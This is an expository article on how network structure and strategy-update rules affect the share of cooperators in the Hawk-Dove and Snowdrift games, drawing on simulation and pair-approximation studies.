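# How network structure and update rules affect cooperation in the two-player Hawk-Dove and Snowdrift games

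## The game, the well-mixed result and the network model

The Hawk-Dove game is a two-player game in which each side does best by doing the opposite of the other. Biologists use it to describe animals that contest food, territory or mates. Political scientists know it as Chicken, and researchers who study cooperation usually call it the Snowdrift game. In evolutionary game theory, each player carries a strategy, and strategies that earn higher payoffs spread by reproduction or imitation, so players need not reason about the game. Theorists work out which mixture of strategies lasts. In a large population where everyone meets everyone, peaceful and aggressive players coexist. But real animals and people mostly meet their neighbours, so since the 1990s theorists have placed the game on grids and networks to find out whether this helps or hurts the peaceful players.

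### The original game

The Hawk-Dove game grew out of the question of why animals often hold back in fights. In many snake species the males wrestle without using their fangs, and mule deer bucks crash antlers together but do not attack an opponent that turns away and exposes its side. Maynard Smith and Price (1973), in *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, doubted the accepted explanation that restraint exists because it is good for the species, and looked for ways it might benefit the individual animal. They simulated contests in which two animals took turns. On each turn, an animal could use a conventional tactic such as a threat, use a dangerous tactic that seriously injured the opponent with probability 0.10, or retreat. An animal gained 60 points for winning, lost 100 for a serious injury and lost 2 for a scratch. If it escaped serious injury, it also gained up to 20 points for a short contest.

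The simulation had five strategies, none of them called Dove. Hawk always used dangerous tactics until it was badly hurt or its opponent left. Mouse never used dangerous tactics and fled as soon as its opponent used them. Bully, Retaliator and Prober-Retaliator differed in when they escalated and how they responded to escalation. Over 2,000 contests for each of the fifteen pairings, Hawks averaged −19.5 points against other Hawks, while Mice averaged 19.5 against Hawks, so Mice could spread in a population of Hawks. Retaliator, which started conventionally and hit back, did better because no other strategy could outscore it once it was common. Maynard Smith and Price called a strategy that resists rivals in this way an evolutionarily stable strategy.

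The modern game already appears in their table of results. A Mouse earned 29 against another Mouse, while a Hawk earned 80 against a Mouse, so Hawks do better when most opponents are Mice. Mice do better when most opponents are Hawks, and a population with only these two strategies would settle at about 43% Mice. Maynard Smith later used just two strategies in his simplest model of fighting. *Evolution and Theory of Games*, in the London Review of Books, describes them as a hawk, which fights dangerously, and a dove, which fights only in ritual form and retreats from a hawk.

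### Two stories, one matrix

Tomassini, Luthi and Giacobini's *Hawks and Doves on Small-World Networks* models the game as a contest between two players for a prize worth G. When two doves meet, one or both give way, and each gets G/2 on average. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk takes the whole prize and the dove leaves unhurt with nothing. Two hawks fight, at an injury cost C, and each gets (G − C)/2 on average. The injury cost exceeds the value of the prize (C > G), so each hawk does worse on average by fighting than it would by running away.

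In the Snowdrift game, as Hauert (2004) describes it in *Cooperation in structured populations*, two drivers are stuck on either side of a snowdrift that blocks the road. Getting home is worth b to each of them, and clearing the snow takes labour worth c, with b > c. If both shovel, they split the work and each gets b − c/2. If only one shovels, both get home, but the shoveller gets b − c and the other driver gets b. If neither shovels, both stay stuck and get 0. A driver who expects the other not to shovel therefore does better by shovelling. Hauert, in *Mathematical Models of Cooperation*, suggests a biological counterpart in some *Staphylococcus* bacteria, which secrete an enzyme that destroys penicillin. Making the enzyme burdens the producer but also protects its neighbours, so a bacterium gains by making less of it near other producers, though making it becomes vital when no others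 do.

Dove and cooperator are thus the same strategy, as are hawk and defector. Game theorists label the four payoffs T (temptation), R (reward), S (sucker's payoff) and P (punishment), and in both games T > R > S > P.

| A player's encounter | Letter | Hawk-Dove | Snowdrift | Common form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk meets dove | T | G | b | 1 + r |
| Dove meets dove | R | G/2 | b − c/2 | 1 |
| Dove meets hawk | S | 0 | b − c | 1 − r |
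| Hawk meets hawk | P | (G − C)/2 | 0 | 0 |

The last column comes from shifting and rescaling the payoffs. If strategies spread according to differences in payoff, adding the same constant to all four entries changes nothing, and multiplying them all by a positive number changes only the speed. Iyer and Killingback (2016), in *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Complex Networks*, make this point for the standard equation of a well-mixed population. For Hawk-Dove, adding (C − G)/2 to every entry brings the hawk-hawk payoff to 0 and the other three to (C + G)/2, C/2 and (C − G)/2. Dividing by C/2 then gives 1 + r, 1 and 1 − r, with r = G/C. Snowdrift needs no added constant, and dividing its payoffs by b − c/2 gives the same three expressions, with r = c/(2b − c).

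One parameter, r, which lies between 0 and 1, now describes the whole game, and a higher r favours hawks. The equivalence no longer holds when players with different numbers of neighbours add up their payoffs, because the first operation, adding a constant to every game, then benefits whoever plays more games.

### The well-mixed share of doves

Let x be the share of doves in a very large population whose members meet at random. A dove meets another dove with probability x and a hawk with probability 1 − x, so on average it earns x + (1 − x)(1 − r), which simplifies to 1 − r + rx. A hawk earns x(1 + r), since it gets nothing from other hawks. Subtract the second from the first and the dove's advantage is 1 − r − x. Doves out-earn hawks whenever their share is below 1 − r, and hawks out-earn doves whenever it is above. The population moves to

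x = 1 − r

from any starting mixture that contains both strategies. In a well-mixed population the same result holds if every individual mixes, playing dove with probability 1 − r and hawk otherwise.

For example, r is 0.6 in a Hawk-Dove game with a prize of 6 and an injury cost of 10, or in a Snowdrift game with b = 4 and c = 3. Doves then settle at 40% of the population. In the common form, a dove earns 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 and a hawk earns 0.4 × 1.6 = 0.64.

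Those 0.64 points are why theorists call this stable coexistence a social dilemma. In a population of doves everyone would earn 1, but a single hawk among them would earn 1.6, so an all-dove population is not stable. *Models of cooperation based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game* (Doebeli and Hauert, 2005) classes the game as a dilemma because the population earns less at equilibrium than it would if everyone cooperated.

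The loss comes entirely from meetings between hawks. A hawk and a dove earn 2 between them, just as two doves do, but the hawk takes the larger share. *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (2025) requires 2R > T + S for Snowdrift to count as a social dilemma, and in the common form of the game the two sides are equal. In a well-mixed population, the average payoff is still highest when everyone is a dove, because random meetings always pair some hawks with each other. On a network, hawks can avoid each other entirely. If hawks and doves alternate like the squares of a chessboard and each player meets only its four nearest neighbours, the average payoff is 1, the same as in a population of all doves, even though only half the players are doves. A higher share of doves on a network therefore does not necessarily mean a higher average payoff.

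In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the two lowest payoffs are in the opposite order from Hawk-Dove (T > R > P > S), so defecting gives the higher payoff whatever the opponent does, and cooperators die out in a well-mixed population. A network can therefore only raise their share from zero, whereas in Hawk-Dove it can raise or lower the share of doves from 1 − r.

Published graphs need some care at this point, because some authors plot cooperation against c/b and others against r, and both quantities go by the name of cost-to-benefit ratio. The conversion is

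r = (c/b) / (2 − c/b).

Iyer and Killingback use c/b rather than r. At c/b = 0.75, r is 0.6, so their well-mixed share of doves is correctly 0.4. A reader who mistook 0.75 for r would expect 0.25 and might attribute the difference to the network, although random mixing alone produces it. The well-mixed share averaged over the whole range also differs, at 0.5 over r and about 0.614 over c/b. Hauert's tutorial correctly translates Hawk-Dove into Snowdrift, with b = (G + C)/2 and c = G, but the formula it then gives for r is actually c/b.

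### Players on a network

In the network model, each player occupies a node and plays the game only with its neighbours, the players it is linked to. Its payoff is either the total or the average per game. It then keeps or changes its strategy according to an update rule, which usually compares its payoff with a neighbour's. Players could compete on one network and copy strategies on another, but Iyer and Killingback, like most researchers, use the same network for both.

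Tomassini and colleagues' simulations are typical. They placed 2,500 players on a network, made a random half of them doves, ran the simulation for 5,000 time steps and averaged the share of doves over the last ten. They repeated this 50 times for each setting. Starting with 10% or 90% doves led to the same long-run results. They then compared the outcome with the line 1 − r, but they warn against expecting an exact match. The line applies to a very large population with random meetings, and two of their three update rules do not lead to the standard well-mixed equation. With those rules, some of the distance from 1 − r may come from the rule itself and would remain without the network. The rule in Hauert's chapter is safer to compare with the line because it approaches the standard equation as populations and neighbourhoods grow.

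Modellers must also decide when players update. Under synchronous updating, everyone plays a round and then updates at the same time using the payoffs from that round, as in a species whose generations do not overlap. Under asynchronous updating, the computer picks one player at random, calculates the payoffs needed for that player's decision, and updates only that player before picking the next. A time step usually consists of as many picks as there are players. Because the picks are random, some players are picked several times in a step and roughly 37% are not picked at all.

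The effect of update timing depends on the rest of the model. Hauert reports in EvoLudo, his online collection of simulations, that timing does not alter the qualitative effect of a lattice when players are pure hawks or doves. Tomassini and colleagues broadly agree, though under one of their copying rules asynchronous updating left noticeably more doves. Timing matters much more when players mix the two strategies. Hauert reports in his tutorial that a lattice then raises cooperation under asynchronous updating and lowers it under synchronous updating. People seldom all reconsider at the same instant, so a result that appears only under synchronous updating deserves some suspicion.

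### Describing the network

A player's degree, written k, is its number of neighbours. All players have the same degree in a regular network, while degrees differ in a heterogeneous one. A hub is a player with far more neighbours than most. The clustering coefficient is the fraction of pairs of a player's neighbours that are linked to each other, averaged over all players. On a square grid where each player has eight neighbours, 12 of the 28 possible pairs are linked, which gives about 0.43. The coefficient is 0 on the same grid with four neighbours, so two studies "on a lattice" may use networks with very different clustering. Iyer and Killingback give 0.27 for a network of about 13,000 Facebook users in New Orleans, whose average degree is 47.5.

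Four kinds of network recur in studies of the game:

- A lattice is a regular grid, usually with opposite edges joined so that no player sits on a border. Neighbourhoods overlap heavily, and it takes many steps to cross from one side to the other.
- A random regular network also gives everyone the same degree but draws the neighbours at random. Large ones have almost no clustering, so they show what a small number of fixed partners does without the overlapping neighbourhoods.
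- A small-world network keeps much of the lattice's clustering and adds shortcuts. Tomassini and colleagues built theirs by visiting every link of an eight-neighbour grid and, with a probability of 1%, 5% or 10%, replacing it with a link between two random players. The average degree stays at eight, though individual degrees begin to vary. Replacing every link produces a random graph.
- A scale-free network has degrees that follow a power law, so a few hubs hold many of the links. The usual recipe, by Barabási and Albert, adds players one at a time and links each newcomer preferentially to players who already have many neighbours. In large networks of this kind, doubling the degree makes a player about eight times rarer.

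None of the four networks accurately represents a real society. Tomassini and colleagues concede that small-world networks lack the communities found in social life, and they set scale-free networks aside as unrealistic for most social networks. The four networks are useful for comparison. A scale-free network and a random regular network with the same average degree differ mainly in how unequal their degrees are, so running the same update rule on both gives a fair idea of how hubs affect cooperation.

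The question is whether the long-run share of doves lies above or below 1 − r, and which modelling choice determines this. Early results conflicted. According to Tomassini and colleagues, Killingback and Doebeli often found more doves on a lattice than the well-mixed theory predicts, Hauert and Doebeli found that a lattice does not seem to favour doves, and Santos and Pacheco found far more cooperation on scale-free networks than on lattices or under random mixing. Recent findings are still mixed. *Dynamical heterogeneity reverses structural suppression of cooperation* (2026) cites evidence from evolutionary games in general that heterogeneous networks can suppress or support cooperation. *Myopic Best Response as a Double-Edged Mechanism in Networked Social Dilemmas* (2026) also describes effects in both directions, depending on the parameters, for Snowdrift players who choose their best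 reply instead of copying others.

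## Copying rules on lattices and small-world networks

Killingback and Doebeli's lattice results conflict with those of Hauert and Doebeli, mostly because their models use different copying rules. The models are otherwise similar, with hawks and doves on a square grid copying successful neighbours.

### Three copying rules

Write π for a player's average payoff per game, and suppose that player i is about to update.

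Under the replicator rule, i picks one neighbour j at random and copies its strategy with probability

(π_j − π_i) / (1 + r) if j earns more than i, and 0 otherwise.

The divisor 1 + r is the largest possible payoff difference between two players in the common form of the game, so the copying probability never exceeds 1. A player never copies a neighbour that earns less. Of the three rules, only this one leads to the standard equation for well-mixed populations.

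Under proportional updating, i and all its neighbours compete for i's place, and i takes the strategy of player j with probability

π_j / (the sum of π over i and its neighbours).

Under this rule, a player can switch to a strategy that is doing worse than its own. The formula doesn't work with negative payoffs, so Tomassini and colleagues added the injury cost C to every payoff, equivalent to adding 1 + r in the common form. This leaves the game's equilibria unchanged but weakens selection, because the highest payoff becomes only twice the lowest.

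Under best-takes-over, i takes the strategy of whoever earns most among itself and its neighbours. Chance plays no part unless there is a tie.

The three rules can give the same dove very different chances of becoming a hawk. With r = 0.6, a dove on an eight-neighbour grid with four dove and four hawk neighbours earns 0.7. Suppose that the neighbouring doves also earn 0.7, three of the hawks earn 0.6 and the fourth earns 1.0. Under best-takes-over, the dove is certain to become a hawk. Under proportional updating, the probability is 44%, the same as if the dove chose at random among itself and its eight neighbours, because four of these nine candidates are hawks and the hawks earn 0.7 on average. Under the replicator rule, the probability is only about 2%, because the dove has to pick the one higher-earning hawk out of eight neighbours and then copies it with probability 0.3/1.6.

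EvoLudo has a faster version of the replicator rule, in which a player compares itself with all its neighbours at once. Each neighbour with a higher payoff succeeds with probability w, equal to the payoff difference divided by 1 + r. If none succeeds, the player keeps its strategy. Otherwise, it copies one neighbour, chosen with probability proportional to w. The dove in the example would switch to hawk about 19% of the time, but would still never copy a neighbour with a lower payoff.

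### More doves in 1996, fewer in 2004

Killingback and Doebeli (1996) used the best-takes-over rule in *Spatial Evolutionary Game Theory*. According to Tomassini and colleagues' summary, the share of doves on the lattice was often higher than 1 − r, and the population showed complex dynamics resembling phase transitions, which do not occur under random mixing.

Hauert and Doebeli (2004) reported the opposite in *Spatial structure often inhibits the evolution of cooperation in the snowdrift game*, relying mainly on the replicator rule. In a later review, they describe three ranges of r. When r is very small, a lattice has more doves than a well-mixed population. At moderate values it already has fewer, and when r is high enough doves disappear from the lattice, although some would survive in a well-mixed population at any r below 1.

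The 2004 study also tested best-takes-over and got the same qualitative result as Killingback and Doebeli, although according to Tomassini and colleagues this result appears only in the supplementary material. The two studies therefore agree on this rule, and their main conclusions differ because each emphasizes a different rule.

An earlier comparison, Hauert's *Effects of Space in 2×2 Games* (2002), suggested the same conclusion. Hauert ran the three kinds of rule on 51 by 51 grids with four or eight neighbours per player, varying T and S separately instead of tying both to r. With eight neighbours, the lattice tended to favour doves when T was below about 2 and strongly favoured hawks above that. Below 2, the outcome depended heavily on the update rule and the initial mixture, and Hauert placed the 1996 result in this region.

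He concluded that space generally favours hawks, but he based this partly on games that the single-parameter model does not cover. In the model's common form, T is 1 + r, so it never exceeds 2. Hawks gained most in games where the temptation is more than twice the reward for mutual cooperation, and no values of G and C with C > G produce such games. He also used short runs, letting each population settle for 24 generations and averaging over the next 24, and he warns that this tends to overstate the share of the rarer strategy.

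Doebeli and Hauert describe the harm to cooperation as robust to changes in neighbourhood size and update rule. The claim seems fair for neighbourhood size, where EvoLudo's simulations on triangular and hexagonal lattices support it, but it is too strong for update rules, given the result in the 2004 supplement. Hauert (2006) is more guarded in *Spatial effects in social dilemmas*, writing that the size of the effect is quite sensitive to the update mechanism and that space may help cooperation in snowdrift-type games but often harms it.

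### Why doves do not form blocks

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperators survive on a lattice by forming large, compact blocks, inside which they meet only each other. Doves in the Snowdrift game form small patches and thin, branching threads. Doebeli and Hauert attribute the loss of doves to exploitation along the threads' long border with hawks.

A simulation in EvoLudo shows the threads developing. It starts with a broad, straight stripe of doves among hawks, with r close to the value at which doves die out. At first the hawks cannot get in and the doves advance. But once the front becomes uneven, hawks break through and reduce the dove territory to a skeleton. Meanwhile, branches of doves grow out among the hawks. Some break off, and even single doves can persist.

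The payoffs on an eight-neighbour grid explain this sequence. At r = 0.75, a dove on a straight front has five dove neighbours and three hawk neighbours and earns 0.72. A hawk on the other side has three dove neighbours and earns 0.66, so hawks copy doves and the front moves forward. If only one hawk has switched, a single dove sticks out from the front. The hawks on either side of it touch four doves each and earn 0.88. The doves in the row behind earn at most 0.81, so they begin to copy these hawks. The dove that sticks out earns the least, 0.53. In general, doves advance along a straight front if r is below 5/6, but if r is above 2/3, a single dove sticking out is enough for hawks to start spreading among the doves behind it.

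The two games also differ in whether isolated cooperators survive. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a lone cooperator earns less than the defectors around it and disappears, so only blocks of cooperators remain. In Snowdrift, a lone dove earns 1 − r from every game, while each hawk next to it has only one dove among its eight neighbors and earns an average of (1 + r)/8 per game. The dove does at least as well as these hawks if r is no higher than 7/9, or about 0.78. Fragments therefore survive and can grow into new branches.

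Fu, Nowak and Hauert (2010), in *Invasion and expansion of cooperators in lattice populations*, studied how such patches take hold. They filled an eight-neighbour lattice with hawks, placed a small square block of doves in the middle and applied the replicator rule to one randomly chosen player at a time. At first the number of doves rose very slowly while the block rearranged itself into a local balance with the hawks nearby. This mixture then spread across the two-dimensional lattice at a steady speed, so the number of doves grew with the square of time until the mixture reached the edge.

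The size of the initial square made no difference. Squares of 9, 25 and 225 doves all succeeded below r ≈ 0.78 and failed above it, as expected if a lone dove can survive up to r = 7/9. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the starting size mattered a great deal, and close to the point of extinction, cooperators needed a cluster of about 60 to survive.

To put a number on the shape of a patch, Fu and colleagues count its internal links, I, and its links to hawks outside, O, and calculate

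γ = (2I − O) / (2I + O).

Every player on this lattice has eight neighbours, so γ = 2q − 1, where q is the share of doves among the doves' neighbours. This gives −1 for a lone dove, about −0.5 for a long straight line of doves, and about 0.7 for a solid 10 by 10 block.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, γ stayed above 0.5, so at least three quarters of a cooperator's neighbours were cooperators. In Snowdrift, γ started near 1 at low r and fell below zero at r ≈ 0.32. At that value of r, only half of a cooperator's neighbours on the lattice were cooperators, compared with 68% of its opponents under random mixing.

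Random mixing gives γ = 1 − 2r, so γ is negative once r exceeds 0.5 even in a well-mixed population, which has no patches. Fu and colleagues describe negative values of γ as negative assortment, which suggests that doves meet hawks more often than they would by chance. At high r, however, a negative γ is weak evidence of harmful clustering without knowing the overall share of doves.

Their pictures and dove counts are easier to interpret. Below r ≈ 0.35, the doves formed one connected region with single hawks scattered through it. Between 0.35 and 0.7, this region broke up into many small branching patches, and near 0.7 most patches consisted of one or two doves. Nearly all players were doves when r was below 0.1. Between 0.1 and 0.78, the share of doves was lower than 1 − r, often by more than 0.1, and beyond 0.78 it was zero.

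This change is gradual, so an early reading of the 2004 result needs correcting. In *Cooperate with thy neighbour?*, Taylor and Day (2004) placed the shift from round clusters to fingers at the border between the two games (r = 1), where the cost of shovelling equals the benefit of getting home, and called the transition perplexing. Fu and colleagues found that the doves had already lost their compact shape far inside the Snowdrift range.

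Fu and colleagues also suggest that biologists could use patch shapes to tell which game a microbial population is playing. Compact patches would point to the Prisoner's Dilemma and filaments to Snowdrift. Filaments might be useful evidence, but compact patches are weaker evidence because Snowdrift also produces them when r is low. The test also assumes that successful types spread to neighbouring sites. *Myopic Best Response as a Double-Edged Mechanism in Networked Social Dilemmas* reports that players who choose their best reply instead of copying form checkerboard-like patterns.

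### The three rules on small-world networks

Tomassini and colleagues extended the comparison from lattices to small-world networks. They ran all three rules on the eight-neighbour grid, its three small-world versions and the fully rewired random graph, with both synchronous and asynchronous updating. They built a new network for every run and averaged each player's payoff over its games, so players with more neighbours did not earn more simply by playing more games.

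Under the replicator rule, the share of doves was mostly below 1 − r on every network, whatever the update timing. This held even on the random graph, which has almost no clustering. Having a few fixed partners is apparently enough to reduce the share of doves, whether or not those partners are linked to each other.

At very low r the result was reversed, as in the 2004 study. A lone hawk among doves earns more than they do, so eventually one of them copies it. Each of the two hawks then has one fewer dove to exploit. If r is below about 0.1, both earn less than any dove next to them, and the pair soon shrinks back to a single hawk. Both hawks can switch to dove in the same step and disappear only if updating is synchronous. Under asynchronous updating, the pair drifts through the network, alternately losing and gaining a member. When pairs meet, they merge into a larger group, which shrinks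 again, so after many steps very few hawks are left.

Under proportional updating, by contrast, more regular networks had more doves at low r. At higher r the order was reversed, and the lattice and small-world networks had fewer doves than the random graph. Regular structure thus increased the share of whichever strategy was already in the majority on the random graph, and asynchronous updating strengthened this effect. Tomassini and colleagues describe this pattern but do not explain it. Hauert had found that more randomness in the update rule generally brings a lattice closer to the well-mixed result, which would fit a rule under which players often copy poorer neighbours.

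Asynchronous updating also left more doves overall under this rule, and here Tomassini and colleagues do offer an explanation. When a hawk copies a neighbouring dove, the two become doves that raise each other's payoffs. When a dove copies a neighbouring hawk, the hawk loses a dove it was exploiting, and both players earn less from each other. On an eight-neighbour grid, being copied raises the dove's average payoff by r/8 in the first case and lowers the hawk's by (1 + r)/8 in the second.

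Synchronous updating makes this feedback unreliable because x may change strategy in the same step that y copies it. For example, a hawk may copy a neighbouring dove just as that dove becomes a hawk, which leaves the new dove beside a hawk. The argument should apply to other copying rules too, but timing mattered much less under the replicator rule, possibly because players switch less often under it. The dove in the earlier example had a 2% chance of switching under the replicator rule and a 44% chance under proportional updating. If switches are rare, two neighbours seldom switch in the same step, so updating them together makes little difference.

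Best-takes-over was the only rule under which network structure clearly raised the share of doves, and it did so with synchronous updating. The share of doves changed in jumps as r varied. On a lattice, a hawk or a dove can have only nine different payoffs at a given r, depending on how many of its neighbours are doves, and the ranking of these payoffs changes only at particular values of r. Players under this rule consider only who earns most, so varying r between those values does not affect their behaviour.

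Under this rule the populations also fluctuated strongly at the start. At r = 0.7 the share of doves fell suddenly from 50%, recovered and then fluctuated less and less. A plausible reason for the fall is that in a random half-and-half mixture, the highest-scoring player in almost any neighbourhood is a hawk with many doves around it. Nearly everyone copies such hawks, which then have few doves left to exploit. Doves did not die out in any run at this value of r.

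Two cases on the eight-neighbour grid help explain why synchronous updating favours doves here. In the first, a block of cooperators has a long straight edge, which advances under Hauert's condition T < S + 5/3, or r < 5/6 in the common form. Under synchronous best-takes-over, all the hawks along this edge switch in the same step, so it stays straight and does not form the bumps that let hawks in. In the second, a lone hawk sits deep inside dove territory. All eight of its neighbours copy it at once, which leaves nine hawks with few doves to exploit. If r is below 3/7, the eight new hawks all turn back into doves in the next step, so the patch alternates between one and nine hawks and never grows larger. When players update one at a time, the edge does not advance evenly and the new hawks do not all switch back together.

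The 1996 result is therefore real, but it holds only when players always identify their richest neighbour correctly and all switch strategies at the same moment. Few animals or people come close to meeting either condition.

The share of doves on the small-world networks was usually closer to the lattice's than to the random graph's. These networks keep most of the lattice's clustering, so Tomassini and colleagues looked to clustering to explain the difference at high r.

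### When a pair of doves survives

Under the replicator rule, doves died out on the lattice and the small-world networks from about r = 0.8, while a few survived on the random graph. A lone dove with eight hawk neighbours cannot survive above r = 7/9 on any of these networks, so lone doves cannot explain the difference. Tomassini and colleagues therefore examined what happens to two adjacent doves.

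At r = 0.8, a well-mixed population would have 20% doves, or about two in every nine players. The example below therefore uses two neighbouring doves surrounded only by hawks. Some of these hawks neighbour one dove and others neighbour both. When each player has eight neighbours, the average payoffs in the common form are as follows.

| Player | Average payoff | At r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Dove in the pair | (8 − 7r)/8 | 0.30 |
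| Hawk touching one dove | (1 + r)/8 | 0.225 |
| Hawk touching both doves | 2(1 + r)/8 | 0.45 |

For r between 2/3 and 7/8, a dove in the pair earns more than the hawks that neighbour only one of the two doves and less than the hawks that neighbour both. It can convert the lower-earning hawks but may itself copy a higher-earning one. Its prospects therefore depend on how many hawks of each kind there are, which clustering affects.

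On the eight-neighbour lattice the clustering coefficient is 3/7. Apart from its partner, each dove has seven neighbours, so on average three of them touch both doves and four touch only one. With asynchronous updating, each of these players has the same chance of being next to update, and each looks at any given neighbour with probability 1/8. These factors cancel, as does the divisor 1 + r. What remains is the number of hawks multiplied by the payoff gap:

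- The chance that the dove converts a hawk is proportional to 4 × (7 − 8r).
- The chance that the dove turns into a hawk is proportional to 3 × (9r − 6).

The second exceeds the first if 27r − 18 > 28 − 32r, which gives r > 46/59, or about 0.78. Synchronous updating gives almost the same threshold. On the random graph the clustering coefficient is about 0.003, so the two doves share almost no hawk neighbours. The hawks around them earn no more than they do until r reaches 7/8. For r between 7/9 and 7/8, lone doves die out on the random graph but pairs can last, which would explain the few doves that survived there.

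The calculation matches the simulations well despite its simplifications. It assumes that the surrounding hawks have no dove neighbours outside the pair, which gives the pair its best chance. It compares only the chances of gaining and losing a dove at the next event, although a pair that gains a third dove may still lose all three later. It also assumes that the pair shares three hawk neighbours, which is the average of four for doves side by side and two for doves on a diagonal. Repeating the calculation for each case shows that a side-by-side pair is more likely to lose a dove than to gain one above r = 0.75, and a diagonal pair above about 0.81.

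The argument also assumes that everyone has eight neighbours, but in the random graph rewiring makes degrees unequal. A hawk with only four neighbours, one of them a dove from the pair, earns (1 + r)/4 on average. At r = 0.8 that is 0.45, which is more than the dove earns, even though the hawk is not connected to the other dove in the pair. The limit of 7/8 is therefore a rough guide for the random graph, and some pairs there will be lost to hawks at lower values of r.

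### Clustering or unequal degrees

Rewiring a lattice both lowers its clustering and makes its degrees unequal, so either change could explain why the last doves survive. Zhong, Zheng and colleagues, in *Networking Effects on Cooperation in Evolutionary Snowdrift Game*, argue that clustering is not the determining factor. They placed 1,000 players on a ring, linked each to its nearest neighbours and rewired a growing share of the links. Like Tomassini and colleagues, they used the replicator rule with averaged payoffs. Over a wide range of r, rewired networks had fewer doves than a well-mixed population but more than the original ring.

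Zhong and colleagues concentrated on two thresholds, the value of r below which hawks die out and the value above which doves die out. On rings without rewiring, adding neighbours raises clustering, and doves survived up to a higher r. Rewiring also let doves survive up to a higher r, even though it lowers clustering. They concluded that clustering could not control the thresholds.

The comparison between rings is not a good test, however, because the number of neighbours changes along with the clustering. A lone dove with k neighbours, all of them hawks, does at least as well as they do if r is no higher than (k − 1)/(k + 1). This limit rises with k whatever the clustering. It also explains why Zhong and colleagues found that, on rings with six or more neighbours, the threshold for doves plus twice the threshold for hawks was about 1. Hawks died out when r was below roughly 1/(k + 1), and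 (k − 1)/(k + 1) equals 1 − 2/(k + 1). For eight neighbours, the thresholds are 1/9 for hawks and 7/9 for doves, which agrees with the results of Tomassini and colleagues and Fu and colleagues on square lattices.

Their evidence from rewiring is stronger, at least for the hawks. As they rewired more links, the standard deviation of the degrees rose and the threshold below which hawks die out fell. A formula relating the two, with one fitted number for each ring size, matched the data closely. The standard deviation rises steeply at first. Rewiring 1% of the links produces 14% of the spread that full rewiring does, but reduces clustering by only about 3%, so the close fit is hard to attribute to clustering.

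Pair approximation, a mathematical method, better separates the two explanations for the extinction of doves at high r. It tracks how often doves and hawks are linked, but leaves out unequal degrees and clustering because it assumes that everyone has the same degree and that a player's neighbours are not linked to each other. Tomassini and colleagues noticed that their random-graph results came close to the curve that Hauert and Doebeli had calculated with pair approximation, so unequal degrees probably made little difference there. Fu and colleagues found that the approximation predicts no extinction of doves in Snowdrift at any r. An improved version that includes the clustering coefficient did predict extinction, though at a higher r than in the simulations. Under the replicator rule, then, having a few fixed partners is enough to push the dove share below 1 − r, and clustering is the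 more likely reason why doves on a lattice disappear completely.

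## Which comes first, birth or death

The copying rules described so far suit players that change their behaviour during their lives. But many animals and microbes keep one strategy for life, so a strategy spreads when the players using it leave more offspring. If every place on the network is occupied, each birth requires a death, and the modeller has to decide which comes first. In the Hawk-Dove game, this decision alone can turn doves from a minority into a large majority.

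Ohtsuki and Nowak (2006), in *The Replicator Equation on Graphs*, compared three rules:

- Under birth-death updating, all players compete to reproduce, and each player's chance is proportional to its fitness. The offspring then replaces a random neighbour of its parent.
- Under death-birth updating, a random player dies. Its neighbours compete for the empty place, again with chances proportional to fitness.
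- Under imitation updating, a random player follows the proportional updating of Tomassini and colleagues. Its own strategy competes with those of its neighbours, with chances proportional to fitness.

*Asymmetric Evolutionary Games* classes birth-death and death-birth as genetic processes and imitation as a cultural one.

### The old payoffs plus a correction

Ohtsuki and Nowak set a player's fitness to 1 − w + w × (total payoff). At w = 1, fitness is simply the payoff. Under weak selection, w is close to zero, so the game only slightly changes a player's chance of reproducing. In a very large well-mixed population, the share of doves x then follows the standard replicator equation, which for the common form of the game is

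dx/dt = x(1 − x)(1 − r − x).

On a large regular network where everyone has k neighbours, with k at least 3, the equation keeps this form. Up to a constant that affects only the speed, it becomes

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(1 − r + m − x),

where m is a correction for local competition. It works as if a dove earned m more from each hawk it met and a hawk earned m less from each dove. Payoffs between two doves or two hawks stay the same. The doves settle at 1 − r + m, or take over if this exceeds 1 and die out if it is below 0.

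Ohtsuki and Nowak give a separate formula for each rule, but all three fit one pattern:

m = [(R − P) − s(T − S)] / (k − 2).

The term R − P is how much more a dove earns against a dove than a hawk earns against a hawk, which matters because neighbours tend to share a strategy. T − S is how much more a hawk earns than a dove when the two meet. Only its weight, s, depends on the update rule. In the common form of the game, R − P is 1 and T − S is 2r, which gives the following results.

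| Update rule | Weight s | Long-run share of doves | At k = 4, r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth-death | 1 | 1 − r + (1 − 2r)/(k − 2) | 30% |
| Imitation | 3/(k + 3) | 1 − r + (k + 3 − 6r)/((k + 3)(k − 2)) | 64% |
| Death-birth | 1/(k + 1) | 1 − r + (k + 1 − 2r)/((k + 1)(k − 2)) | 78% |
| Well-mixed | – | 1 − r | 40% |

The game, the network and the strength of selection are the same in the first three rows.

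### Where the correction comes from

Ohtsuki and Nowak derived the correction using pair approximation, which tracks the links between doves and hawks and assumes that players two steps away have no further influence. The approximation is exact only on an infinite network without loops, but it works well on large random regular networks, where short loops are rare.

Weak selection simplifies the calculation because it separates two speeds. The overall share of doves changes slowly, at a rate proportional to w, while the arrangement of doves and hawks changes much faster. The arrangement therefore settles as if payoffs did not matter. Offspring live next to their parents, so players still have more neighbours of their own kind than they would by chance:

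- A dove's neighbour is a dove with probability ((k − 2)x + 1)/(k − 1).
- A hawk's neighbour is a dove with probability (k − 2)x/(k − 1).

With four neighbours and 40% doves, these probabilities are 60% and 27%. On average, any k − 1 of a player's k neighbours have the same makeup as one copy of the player plus k − 2 random draws from the whole population.

The remaining step is to find out who competes with whom. Under birth-death updating, the share of doves changes only when a dove's offspring replaces a neighbouring hawk, or the reverse. The rivals are thus a dove and a hawk that are linked and have played each other. Writing f for a strategy's average payoff per game under random mixing, their expected totals are

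- dove: S + R + (k − 2)f(dove)
- hawk: T + P + (k − 2)f(hawk).

Subtracting one from the other and dividing by k − 2 gives the well-mixed payoff difference plus the birth-death correction, (R + S − T − P)/(k − 2).

At k = 4, r = 0.6 and 40% doves, a dove linked to a hawk earns 2.68 from its four games and the hawk earns 2.88, so hawks spread. They spread even though the average dove earns 0.76 per game and the average hawk only 0.43, because the highest-earning doves live among other doves and their offspring mostly replace doves. At 30% doves, a linked dove and hawk both earn 2.56, and the share of doves stops falling.

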